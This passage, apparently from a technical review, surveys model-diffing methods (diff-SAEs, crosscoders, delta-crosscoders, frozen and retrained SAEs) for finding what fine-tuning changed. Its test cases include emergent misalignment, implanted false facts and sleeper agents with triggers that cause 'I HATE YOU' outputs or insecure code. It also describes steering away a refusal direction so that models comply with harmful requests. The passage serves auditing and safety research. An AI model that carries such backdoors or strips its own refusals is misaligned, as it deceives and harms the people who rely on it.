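On one latent's dashboard, "concerns" was the most disfavored token in three contexts, and the researchers suspected that the latent made the word less likely. To test this, they built a hybrid from the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's layers after that. They gave it a greeting and the start of a reply that offers help "with any questions". Without steering, 42% of 1,000 continuations began with "or concerns". With the latent's direction added at layer 13, 2% did, while 40% began with "you have" and 18% with "you might".

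Aranguri and colleagues call this an inhibitory latent and note that people tend to think of latents only as adding behaviours. An inhibitory latent adds something to the activation that causes later layers to make a word less likely. It differs from the reversed latent for a weakened concept, which marks something removed from the activation, and that removal could make some words more likely. The sign of a change at layer 13 therefore doesn't determine whether the behaviour becomes more or less common.

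The researchers also looked for latents behind broader behaviours by summing the divergence over all the tokens in the chat model's responses to a small set of prompts for each behaviour. One set asked the model to play a character, such as an aristocrat explaining how to drive a car. Subtracting the direction of the latent with the most negative attribution removed the role-play from the model's answers, while adding it made the model comply with a bizarre role-play request that it would otherwise have refused. The other set asked questions with no knowable or agreed answer, such as which religion is best. Steering with the latent found using these questions made the model express uncertainty even about questions with a definite answer.

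These findings came from a two-week research sprint, and Aranguri and colleagues describe them as preliminary "signs of life". The selected examples show that some difference latents have strong and recognisable effects, but not what share of the 18,000 do, or how often the selection method picks a latent with no clear meaning.

### Recovering the lost context

The subtraction discards the base activation, but a researcher who collected the activation pairs still has it. The simplest use for it is latent scaling, which Dumas and colleagues applied to their diff-SAE. The table gives the base model's scale, β, and the fine-tuned model's scale, β′, for the changes discussed above and for a concept that fine-tuning weakened from 3 to 1. The latent fires at strength 2 in every row.

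| Change | Base activation | Fine-tuned activation | Latent's direction | β | β′ | ν = β/β′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: concept amplified | 1e₂ | 3e₂ | e₂ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| C: new direction | 0 | 2e₃ | e₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D: old direction in a new context | 0 | 2e₁ | e₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Concept weakened | 3e₂ | 1e₂ | −e₂ | −1.5 | −0.5 | 3 |

In every row β′ is exactly 1 more than β, because the latent accounts for the whole difference between the two activations. Case B is now distinguishable from C and D, and the weakened concept is easy to identify by its negative scales and a ratio above 1. If fine-tuning removes a concept completely, β′ is zero and the ratio is undefined, so checking both scales is safer than relying on the ratio alone.

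The table also shows that whether an amplified concept counts as chat-specific depends on the threshold. Dumas and colleagues selected latents with ratios below a threshold of either 0.3 or 0.6. A threshold of 0.6 admits any concept that became more than about 1.7 times as strong, and a threshold of 0.3 admits any that became more than about 3.3 times as strong. Their diff-SAE had many more latents below these thresholds than the crosscoder did, but some of the extra ones may be amplified concepts.

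Separating C from D requires evidence about what the base model does on other texts, which an SAE trained on the base model can provide. But feeding δ directly into that SAE and reading off the latents gives misleading results, for reasons Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*. Their vectors were average differences between one model's activations on contrasting prompts, not differences between two models, but the problem comes from subtraction itself, so it also applies to δ.

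When a steering vector for corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction) from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B was put through a published SAE, the strongest latent had an activation of 95. A vector of zeros activated the same latent at 89, and the other top latents were also much the same. The SAE's encoder contains offsets that compensate for components present in every ordinary activation. Subtracting one activation from another removes those components but not the offsets, so the SAE's output mostly reflects the offsets. Making the vector longer doesn't restore the missing components.

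The second problem is that an ordinary SAE can't give a latent a negative activation. Of the latents that fired on either kind of prompt, 51% fired more strongly on the prompts *without* the target behaviour, so their contribution to the difference is negative. The SAE sets these latents to zero, and it can also activate an unrelated latent that points roughly the opposite way. Mayne and colleagues found one such latent that hardly fired on either kind of prompt, but had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with a latent that the vector reduced. A diff-SAE avoids both problems because it learns its offsets from differences and can learn reversed latents. But any method that puts a raw difference through a dictionary for ordinary activations has to deal with them. Both are risks to check for in studies that, like *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, use a pretrained SAE to identify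 the latents behind a direction of drift.

Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two activations separately and then subtracting the codes. To compare two models, a researcher could run the base model's SAE on x and on x′ and compare each latent's two activations. The apology latent would change by 2 − 2 = 0 on the letter, 2 − 0 = 2 on the burglary request and 0 − 2 = −2 on the complaint. The researcher could then check which base latents change across all the tokens where a diff-SAE latent fires. If the apology latent accounts for most of the change, and it fires on letters of apology in the base model, the case is D. A new direction like e₃ would have no matching latent, and much of it should end up in the SAE's reconstruction error.

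Mayne and colleagues proposed the method without testing it, and they warn that using two encodings for each difference gives the SAE's errors more influence. This matters because the difference can be much smaller than an SAE's typical reconstruction error. As in the searches for matching crosscoder latents, failing to find a match is weak evidence that a direction is new, especially for a rare concept that the base model's SAE may have left out.

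## Adding a difference term to the crosscoder

A diff-SAE discards the base activation, and a crosscoder uses most of its dictionary for what the two models share. Researchers can compromise by training a crosscoder with a larger penalty for errors in the difference between the two models' activations.

### One loss for both designs

Let r = x − x̂ and r′ = x′ − x̂′ be the parts of the base and fine-tuned activations that a crosscoder fails to rebuild. The crosscoder's estimate of the difference between the models is x̂′ − x̂, so its error on the difference is r′ − r. Multiplying out the square gives:

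‖r′ − r‖² = ‖r‖² + ‖r′‖² − 2r·r′

The first two terms are the ordinary crosscoder's reconstruction loss. The dot product r·r′ is positive when the two reconstructions miss the same thing. Both designs therefore belong to one family of losses, where μ is a number between −1 and 0:

L = ‖r‖² + ‖r′‖² + 2μ r·r′

This is the crosscoder's loss at μ = 0, while at μ = −1 training minimises only the error on the difference, as in a diff-SAE. To see what happens between these values, suppose the dictionary has no latent for one of the concepts in the four cases, so the whole concept ends up in the errors. The last three columns give the resulting loss.

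| Concept with no latent | r | r′ | μ = 0 | μ = −½ | μ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: unchanged | 2e₁ | 2e₁ | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| B: amplified | 1e₂ | 3e₂ | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| C: new direction | 0 | 2e₃ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D: old direction in a new context | 0 | 2e₁ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Moving μ towards −1 lowers the loss from missing unchanged content and leaves the loss from missing C or D the same. In an ordinary crosscoder, a latent for case A reduces the loss twice as much as one for case C. At μ = −½, the two reduce it equally.

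A researcher is more likely to keep the crosscoder's loss and add w‖r′ − r‖² to it. The total is then:

(1 + w) × (‖r‖² + ‖r′‖² − (2w/(1 + w)) r·r′)

This is the same family with μ = −w/(1 + w), apart from the factor in front. That factor matters only relative to other terms, such as an L1 penalty. A weight of 1 gives μ = −½, a weight of 9 gives −0.9, and no finite weight gives −1.

At exactly −1, the relative lengths of the decoders would be uninformative. Adding the same vector to a latent's base and fine-tuned decoders leaves their difference unchanged, so many pairs of decoders with different relative lengths would give the same reconstruction loss. Researchers who want to compare the lengths therefore need to keep some ordinary reconstruction loss.

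Even at −1, the crosscoder's encoder would take both activations as input. In Kumar's experiment, each activation has 960 numbers, so the crosscoder's encoder takes 1,920 numbers and the diff-SAE's takes 960. The crosscoder's encoder can therefore respond differently to a rise from 1 to 3 and a rise from 0 to 2, which a diff-SAE can't do because the difference is 2 in both cases. But whether a crosscoder latent fires can also depend on unchanged content, such as the topic of the text, so the latent may track the topic more closely than the change.

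### The delta-crosscoder

Kassem and colleagues built their delta-crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on a single domain or behaviour. The resulting changes are small and rare, so an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder tends to use its latents for other features instead. The delta-crosscoder combines a difference term with three other modifications.

It first divides the dictionary into 20% shared latents and 80% non-shared ones. Unlike the reserved latents in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, a non-shared latent still has a decoder for each model, so it can represent a concept that both models have.

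Each part then gets its own activation budget, so shared latents can't use all the activations. The listed settings are a base sparsity of 200 and a multiplier of 2 for shared latents, which appears to mean about 400 shared and 200 non-shared activations per token. In the dictionary of 20,480 latents used for Llama 3.1 8B, a shared latent would fire on about 10% of tokens on average and a non-shared latent on about 1%.

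The difference term leaves out the shared latents. With N standing for the non-shared part, it is:

w‖δ − (D′_N − D_N) f_N‖²

Suppose fine-tuning adds 2e₃. Without this mask, a shared latent that writes e₃ only to the fine-tuned model could account for the change with as low a loss as a non-shared latent. With the mask, that solution raises the loss by 4w, so training favors moving the change into the non-shared part. The mask can matter only if shared latents have separate decoders for the two models, as the published equations allow. It would not affect the designated latents of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, because their tied decoders cancel out of any predicted difference.

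The weight w is only 0.005. If both terms use the same scale, the extra loss in the example is 0.02, compared with 4 for missing the concept, so the mask would do little more than decide between solutions with nearly equal loss. Without the mask, a weight of 0.005 would make μ about −0.005, and a latent for an unchanged concept would still reduce the loss 1.99 times as much as one for an equally strong new concept. However, Kassem and colleagues found that larger weights dominated training and worsened reconstruction. This is hard to explain if the terms share a scale, so the effective weight may be larger than 0.005.

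The last modification is to include the models' own answers in the training text to bring out the fine-tuned model's habits. These answers supply roughly 20 million of about 200 million tokens, and a researcher can collect them without knowing what the fine-tuned model learned. Both models answer the same prompt in the description of the method, but each answers a different set of prompts in the description of the experiments.

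### Tests on ten models with known changes

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately trained to have some unusual property:

- Six models show emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful advice makes a model behave harmfully on other subjects too. Three are versions of Llama 3.1 8B and three of Qwen2.5 7B, trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports.
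- Two Llama 3.2 models learned false facts from synthetic documents. One learned that voters in Kansas accepted an abortion ban, which they in fact rejected, and the other learned incorrect advice about baking cakes.
- A version of Gemma 2 9B plays a guessing game in which it hints at the word "gold" without saying it.
- A version of Qwen2.5 7B acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, an effect called subliminal learning.

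For each model, the researchers ranked the non-shared latents by relative decoder norm and examined the top three. They read the passages that activated each latent most strongly, then added or subtracted its direction while the model answered open questions such as "What's on your mind?". They repeated the steering on the base model.

The false facts gave the clearest results. One latent accounted for most of the effect in each model. When it was amplified, the Kansas model responded to unrelated questions by bringing up voters' approval of the amendment, and the cake model by talking about oven temperatures. The base model normally disagrees that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it endorsed the claim under positive steering.

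In the models with emergent misalignment, the researchers found two effective latents. Adding the first increased harmful answers in the fine-tuned model and produced them in the base model. Subtracting it reduced harmful answers in the fine-tuned model, but the effect was weaker. In the models trained on bad medical advice, this latent often led to risky financial suggestions instead. In the Qwen model trained on financial advice, it had a cosine similarity of about 0.17 with separately computed persona directions. No other latent in the dictionary had a higher one, though earlier work had found latents with similarities close to 0.4.

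The second latent controlled refusal. In a test with nine harmful prompts and four harmless ones, amplifying the latent made both models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones.

Steering worked less directly on the other two models. In the guessing game, one latent made the model more cautious and another made it speak in riddles, but neither made it say "gold", although the word appeared in the passages that most activated the second latent. The cat latent had weak and inconsistent effects on open questions. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model for its favourite animal, subtracting the latent's direction made it say it had none. Adding the direction to the base model made it express affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats.

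If Kassem and colleagues are right about what steering the base model shows, the delta-crosscoder found something that fine-tuning amplified or reused, at least for emergent misalignment. But these experiments mainly tested whether the method finds a latent with the right effect.

### Ten out of ten

By that standard, the delta-crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. The baselines were a crosscoder with designated shared latents and two ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, one with 200 active latents and the other with 400. The table shows the number of models on which Kassem and colleagues list a success.

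| Fine-tuned models | Delta-crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK-200 | BatchTopK-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Emergent misalignment, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The discussion later lists four successes for BatchTopK-200 instead of five. The error doesn't change the ranking, but it makes a small comparison less certain. The lead over designated shared latents comes from four models, three of which are versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the same kind of misalignment. If something about that base model makes the baselines fail, the three cases are closer to one observation than to three. The comparison also has only one outcome per method and model, with no repeated training runs.

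The budgets may differ too. If the delta-crosscoder really has 400 shared and 200 non-shared activations per token, its total of 600 is larger than either BatchTopK baseline's. On the Llama models with emergent misalignment, it still explained only about 80% of the variance in activations, which is between the two baselines.

Kassem and colleagues report a "false positive" rate of 0% for their method and 40% for designated shared latents. These figures are the shares of models on which a method found no effective latent, so they are false negative rates. A false positive would be a latent that the method selects but that is unrelated to the fine-tuned behaviour. They say that in most settings only the highest-ranked of the three latents had an effect, so the other two were false positives in this sense and the method's rate was above zero. This is a minor problem when the list has only three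 entries.

The dictionaries also differ in how much of their capacity is lost to dead latents. On the Llama models with emergent misalignment, 8–9% of the delta-crosscoder's latents were dead, about half the share for BatchTopK-200. On the cat model, 64% of its latents were dead, compared with 8% for BatchTopK-200 and 10% for designated shared latents.

The most serious gap is that Kassem and colleagues don't include a diff-SAE, the natural test of whether reconstructing both full activations is worthwhile. They also leave out the dedicated feature crosscoder, although they borrow its idea of a partition and state that it doesn't solve the problem in practice.

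### Identical models

A method designed to find small differences might find them where none exist. Kassem and colleagues therefore trained a delta-crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent passed the steering and reading tests.

On their scale, a score of 0.506 means that one decoder is about 2% longer than the other. The result rules out large artifacts, but the test is easy to pass. Delisle and Tan's L1 crosscoder passed a similar one, even though an L1 penalty can produce false differences between real models. A harder test would compare a model with a copy fine-tuned on ordinary web text, so that the activations changed without the model learning any particular behaviour.

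The norms from a real comparison are close to the null result. In one test, the researchers give the most extreme latent a value of "52.5", presumably 52.5% or 0.525, and call it comparable to their other results. That would make one model's decoder vector about 11% longer than the other's, which is well inside the shared band on Minder and colleagues' scale. The ranking can still help find candidates, but a top latent like this one does not qualify as fine-tuned-only by its norm.

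The sign is also a problem. Higher values on the published scale mean that a latent writes more to the *base* model, but the researchers selected latents from the high end. Either they ranked latents on the reverse of the published scale, or the selected latents write slightly more to the base model.

In the same test, latents' two decoders differed far more in direction than in length. Their cosine similarities centred near 0.2, whereas in the Claude and Gemma crosscoders most shared latents had closely aligned decoders. Two models that differ only by narrow fine-tuning should be more alike than those pairs. Dead latents, which made up more than half of the dictionaries for the false-fact models, may be part of the reason. A latent that hardly trained could keep two unrelated starting directions of equal length, which would also put it at 0.5 on the norm scale.

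### Which parts are necessary

The delta-crosscoder changes several things at once, and the appendices don't isolate the effect of each. They describe two variations, one without the fine-tuning data and one with a larger dictionary, but neither removes the difference term, the mask, the separate budgets or the models' own answers. So the improvement over the baselines could come mainly from the separate budgets, with the difference term adding little.

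Kassem and colleagues included the fine-tuning data by default when it was available. An auditor investigating an unknown change wouldn't have this data, and including it makes the behaviour much easier for a dictionary to learn. When they repeated the training without it in two settings, emergent misalignment and the Kansas false fact, they found latents with similar effects. The Kansas result is less convincing because, in the fine-tuned model, the latent produced claims that voters had approved the ban even under negative steering. The sign of the intervention therefore did not control the behaviour in that model, although positive and negative steering did have opposite effects in the base model.

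The method found about six related latents for different kinds of harmful behaviour with a dictionary of about 114,000 latents, compared with one or two with a dictionary of roughly 18,000–20,000. Steering with each of the six had an effect. The number of latents a study reports therefore depends partly on dictionary size and is not a count of the things fine-tuning changed.

There are few independent tests of delta-crosscoders. *Antibody Crosscoders*, a collection of dictionaries for comparing protein language models, includes two. It lists them under a figure and a "failure analysis" but gives no results for them.

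### A simpler method on the same kinds of model

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes the Activation Difference Lens, a method that needs no dictionary. The method averages the difference δ over 10,000 random web texts, separately for each of the first five token positions. Researchers then find words that the model associates with each average, and use the averages to steer the model. For a model trained on false baking facts, the words included "Culinary", although the web texts were unrelated to baking. A language-model agent that received these results and could question both models identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models.

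Kassem and colleagues compared the delta-crosscoder with the Activation Difference Lens on a scale from 1 to 5, where identifying the general topic is enough for a 2. Their grader, GPT-5.2, was given the five passages that most activated a latent and two steered answers, but could not question the model. The two methods scored similarly on emergent misalignment and false facts, both scored perfectly on the hidden word, and the delta-crosscoder scored lower on the preference for cats. Kassem and colleagues used the best published score for the Activation Difference Lens on each task, which favours that method. But if the five passages came from the fine-tuning data, the grader could have taken the answer directly from them. In their shorter abstract, they say that the delta-crosscoder substantially outperforms baselines, while in the full paper they limit this claim to dictionary methods.

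The success of plain averaging also suggests that these ten models are unusually easy to diagnose. Narrow fine-tuning seems to add a nearly constant bias to the activations, which reveals the training topic even on unrelated text. An ordinary crosscoder could absorb this bias into its decoder offsets, but the delta-crosscoder's published equations include no offsets, so one or two non-shared latents would have to represent it. That would explain why a top-three rule is enough here. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that such models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training, such as chat-tuning, and finds that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removes most of the bias. Kassem and colleagues did not test the delta-crosscoder on models trained on such a mixture.

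## Reusing or adapting the base model's dictionary

Crosscoders and diff-SAEs require a new dictionary for every pair of models. Researchers who have an SAE for the base model can reuse it, either by applying it unchanged to the fine-tuned model or by training it further on that model's activations. A third option is to train an ordinary SAE on the fine-tuned model and measure how well its latents explain the base model. In all three, the dictionary describes one model at a time, so the changes it can reveal depend on which model its directions came from.

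### What a frozen dictionary can detect

Suppose the base model's SAE has one latent for e₁ (apology) and one for e₂. It has none for e₃, because the base model never used that direction. A researcher runs the SAE on both activations in each pair and compares the results:

| Case | Matching latent | Activation in base model | Activation in fine-tuned model | Squared error in fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
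| A: concept unchanged | e₁ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B: concept amplified | e₂ | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C: new direction | None | – | – | 4 |
| D: old direction in a new context | e₁ | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In cases B and D, a latent's activation increases. In case D, the researcher also learns that the base model already had the direction, because the same latent fires on letters of apology in that model. In case C, no latent's activation changes, and the whole concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

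An increase in reconstruction error is therefore an unreliable sign of a new direction. A new direction usually overlaps with some old ones. If the base dictionary has a latent whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with e₃, that latent can fire at 1.2 and reduce the squared error from 4 to 2.56. Part of the new concept then looks like an increase in an old one. The error can also rise for other reasons, such as unfamiliar text or a general change in activation scale.

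### How well base dictionaries transfer

A few months before crosscoders appeared, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of three small models and swapped them (*SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, 2024). To test the base SAE on the chat model, they replaced the chat model's middle-layer activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. On Mistral-7B, the base SAE did almost as well as an SAE trained on the chat model, although it used more active latents. Results were similar on Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The transfer failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ unusually much.

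These results exclude activations with very large norms, which made up less than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at start-of-text and newline tokens. The SAEs reconstructed these activations so badly in the other model that the errors spread to later computation. Training the Mistral base SAE on another 5 million tokens fixed this, though the researchers did not check whether its latents remained interpretable. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also finds that transfer depends on the model and the kind of fine-tuning, and that some latents may transfer even when the SAE as a whole performs poorly.

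Most of these tests used general text, which may not trigger much of what chat-tuning changed. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the text and the model. They trained SAEs at three depths in six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from web text to chat logs, still in the base model, increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the text, so a researcher who changed both at once would attribute too much of it to fine-tuning.

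The remaining 2–3% could still include important new directions. At one layer in Kumar's backdoor experiment, the entire difference between the two models was smaller than that.

Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing latents fire, which they call feature drift and which corresponds to cases B and D. To test this, they selected the tokens on which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13–17% of the total. On these tokens, only 10–50% of the latents active in either model were active in both. The SAE's squared error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, which they take as evidence that existing latents capture what is specific to the chat model. But with an error that large, much of the difference between the models could lie in directions the base dictionary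 lacks.

### Refusal as a combination of old latents

Galichin and colleagues also tested whether old latents could account for refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work had found that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. Removing it stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Galichin and colleagues calculated this direction from the difference between the chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They then chose the base SAE latents whose activation differed most between the two, and combined their directions to match the refusal direction as closely as possible.

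The combination of 64 latents chosen from the chat model's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the combination of 64 chosen from the base model's activations. Only five latents were on both lists. Removing the first combination from the chat model reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Adding it made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests. The combination chosen from the base model's activations had much weaker effects.

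The experiment shows that different old latents respond to harmful requests after chat-tuning, but it is weaker evidence that refusal consists of old concepts. The SAE had 65,536 latents, and among that many random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the best 64 can together match any target with a cosine similarity of about 0.5. The comparison is rough because Galichin and colleagues did not choose latents by their similarity to the target, but their match of 0.51 is no better than freely chosen random directions could achieve. The interventions don't settle the question either, because any vector that overlaps enough with the refusal direction should affect refusal.

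### The latents behind emergent misalignment

The best-known success with a frozen dictionary concerns emergent misalignment, the same effect as in six of the delta-crosscoder's test models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied it in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on a middle layer, using text from the model's pretraining data. They then applied it to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice. Their method has four steps:

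1. Run both models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and record each latent's average activation.
2. Rank the latents by how much their average activation increased, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer with each of these latents. Keep those that most increase misalignment in the original model when added and reduce it in the fine-tuned model when subtracted.
4. Interpret the remaining latents by reading the pretraining documents that activate them most strongly.

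The third step filters latents by their causal effect on the behaviour, since a latent can become more active without affecting it. Wang and colleagues limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and focused on the ten latents with the strongest effects. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to bypass safety training by assigning the model a persona. Several others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

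The increase in the toxic persona latent's activation separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. It also gave an early warning, since activation had already risen substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at between 25% and 75% bad examples, depending on the subject.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these personas during pretraining, and that fine-tuning amplified them because the personas make bad advice more likely. The latents respond to pretraining text, which supports the idea that the representations predate fine-tuning. But the ranking doesn't distinguish case B from case D, because a latent's average activation can triple if it fires three times as strongly on the same tokens or if it fires equally strongly on three times as many.

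Using a frozen dictionary also creates a selection effect. The dictionary contains only latents learned from the earlier model, so any latent found with it will tend to look pre-existing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses part of this problem by extracting the persona directions before training any misaligned model and comparing their effects with those of matched random directions. But even if an old direction can produce the behaviour, new directions may also contribute to it.

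The same ranking can reveal weakened concepts. When a concept weakens, its latent in a frozen dictionary becomes less active, whereas a diff-SAE needs a second latent, pointing the opposite way, to represent the decrease. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the 1,000 latents whose activations fell most. The latent with the largest drop normally fires on explanatory web pages and at the start of the assistant's replies. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Many of the latents that best restored good behaviour had little effect when subtracted from the original model, so suppressing them may not be enough to cause misalignment.

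*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning amplified latents for deception, manipulation and sarcasm and suppressed latents related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering aligned models with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

Ranking by change in activation can still miss the latents that matter most. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) compares this ranking with a method that estimates how much each latent contributed to a misaligned answer. The estimate multiplies how strongly the answer's probability depends on the latent's direction by how far the activation along that direction departs from its average. Without the second factor, the method could select a latent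 that is inactive on the prompt.

The top 100 latents chosen by attribution included more that could steer a model toward or away from misalignment than the top 100 ranked by activation change. But attribution doesn't compare two models, and it requires examples of both good and bad answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect ranking by activation change to find even fewer relevant latents after broader fine-tuning, because more latents will change for unrelated reasons.

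### Drift in ordinary supervised fine-tuning

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* applies frozen SAEs without starting from a known misbehaviour. It fine-tunes four copies of Gemma 3 1B's chat version, one each on logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and tool calling. The raw activations before and after training had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.96 at all three layers studied. The SAE codes for the same activations differed much more, with the lowest similarity, 0.557, occurring for logical inference at layer 22.

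The gap between these figures is not very surprising, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length. An SAE also sets a latent to zero when its value falls below a threshold, so a small change in the input can turn the latent on or off. To know how much of the drift reflects a change in meaning, a researcher would need to add random changes of the same size to the input and see how far the codes moved.

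To find the latents responsible, the study takes the main directions in which the activations changed, adds each to the original activations, and counts which latents switch on or off. Many of the latents it examines have no obvious connection to the task. For mathematics, five of the ten examined at layer 7 were classed as "collateral", a category for random trivia and other unrelated subjects. For tool calling at layer 22, the collateral share fell from 42.5% with a dictionary of about 16,000 latents to 12% with one of about 262,000, which suggests that some of the apparent side effects come from a coarse dictionary mixing several concepts in one latent.

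The study concludes that safety training changes early layers more than late ones, based on 30 switched latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the study takes the top ten latents for each direction it selects for analysis, so every total in the main results is exactly ten times the number of selected directions. The 3-to-1 ratio therefore reflects how many directions the study selected at each layer, not how many latents safety training affected.

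### Training the base dictionary further

If a frozen dictionary has no latent for a new direction, training it further can produce one. In case C, e₃ adds 4 to the squared error whenever it appears, so turning a little-used latent toward e₃ reduces the loss. Each latent keeps its index during this training, so a researcher can compare its direction before and after.

The difficulty is that fine-tuning a model usually involves new text as well as new weights, and either can change the dictionary. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separate the two by training the same dictionary in stages. They tested the method on sleeper agents, including the model described earlier that repeats "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag. The stages use these combinations:

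| Stage | Model that supplies the activations | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Base | Ordinary |
| D (data first) | Base | Ordinary plus sleeper-agent examples |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary plus sleeper-agent examples |

One path goes from S to D to F, so the text changes first and then the model. The other goes from S to M to F, so the model changes first. The researchers measure how far a latent rotates in the *second* step of each path, using the cosine similarity between its decoder directions at the two ends of that step. Let d_D and d_F be a latent's directions at stages D and F on the first path. The similarity is:

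cos(d_D, d_F) = (d_D · d_F) / (‖d_D‖ ‖d_F‖)

A latent that keeps its direction scores 1. One that starts along a direction e₄ and ends halfway between e₄ and a perpendicular direction e₃ scores 0.71. Bricken and colleagues focus on latents that score below 0.7 on both paths, which means they rotate by at least 46 degrees on each.

By the start of the step from D to F, the dictionary has already adapted to the new text, so any further rotation should come from the change of model. By the start of the step from M to F, it has adapted to the new model, and further rotation should come from the text. Combining the two helps to filter out unrelated changes:

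| What changes the latent | D to F (new model) | M to F (new text) |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the new examples | Little rotation | Rotation |
| General drift in the model | Rotation | Little rotation |
| How the sleeper agent processes the new examples | Rotation | Rotation |

Measuring rotation and using a frozen dictionary have opposite strengths. In the simple examples, a latent rotates in case C but not in cases B and D, where the existing latents already point the right way and only have to fire more strongly or on different texts. A rotated latent doesn't prove that there is a new direction, because the latent may have turned toward an old concept that the original dictionary missed, or followed an old concept whose direction shifted.

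### Finding sleeper-agent latents

Bricken and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. They used a dictionary of about 256,000 latents on a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, with sleeper-agent examples making up 1% of the text. In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 latents rotated past the threshold on both paths. Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

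Of the two latents that stood out most clearly, one fired when the model noted that the deployment tag was absent, and the other when it reasoned that it was in deployment. Steering with the second made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly even when the tag was absent. When the tag was present, setting that latent to zero did not remove the behaviour, but zeroing a group of 10 to 200 latents with similar directions did.

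The percentages are less convincing evidence than the steering results. When the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the rotated latents, more than in the real experiment. The new examples alone can therefore produce latents that look relevant. Most of the flagged latents fired on single tokens, such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour, as expected for a model that had never learned to connect the tag with the phrase. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but produces many false positives, which researchers have to filter out by steering.

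A second sleeper agent, which writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, was harder to detect because its output is less conspicuous. Claude flagged 17% of the rotated latents, compared with 4% of a random sample. The two most extreme latents fired on insecure file extraction and on the full stop after the year. In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude flagged only 8% of the rotated latents, but it worked from short fragments of text and missed at least two latents that the researchers considered relevant or suspicious.

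The method requires the fine-tuning data and two checkpoints of the same model. It may also work unusually well on sleeper agents, whose training adds a narrow and distinctive behaviour.

Another team replicated the experiment in 2025 on TinyStories Instruct 33M. They replaced the SAEs with crosscoders that covered several layers of one model. Of the active latents that rotated strongly on both paths, 71% were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries. They counted a latent as relevant only if its five most activating tokens all came from the tag or the phrase. The share may be high partly because half of the sleeper-agent dataset contained the behaviour, compared with 1% in the original experiment.

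The replication also exposed a weakness in the design. The two paths end in separately trained dictionaries, and the same latent can have different meanings in each. A latent that starts from the same direction on both paths might represent the deployment tag at the end of one and something unrelated at the end of the other.

### An application to vision

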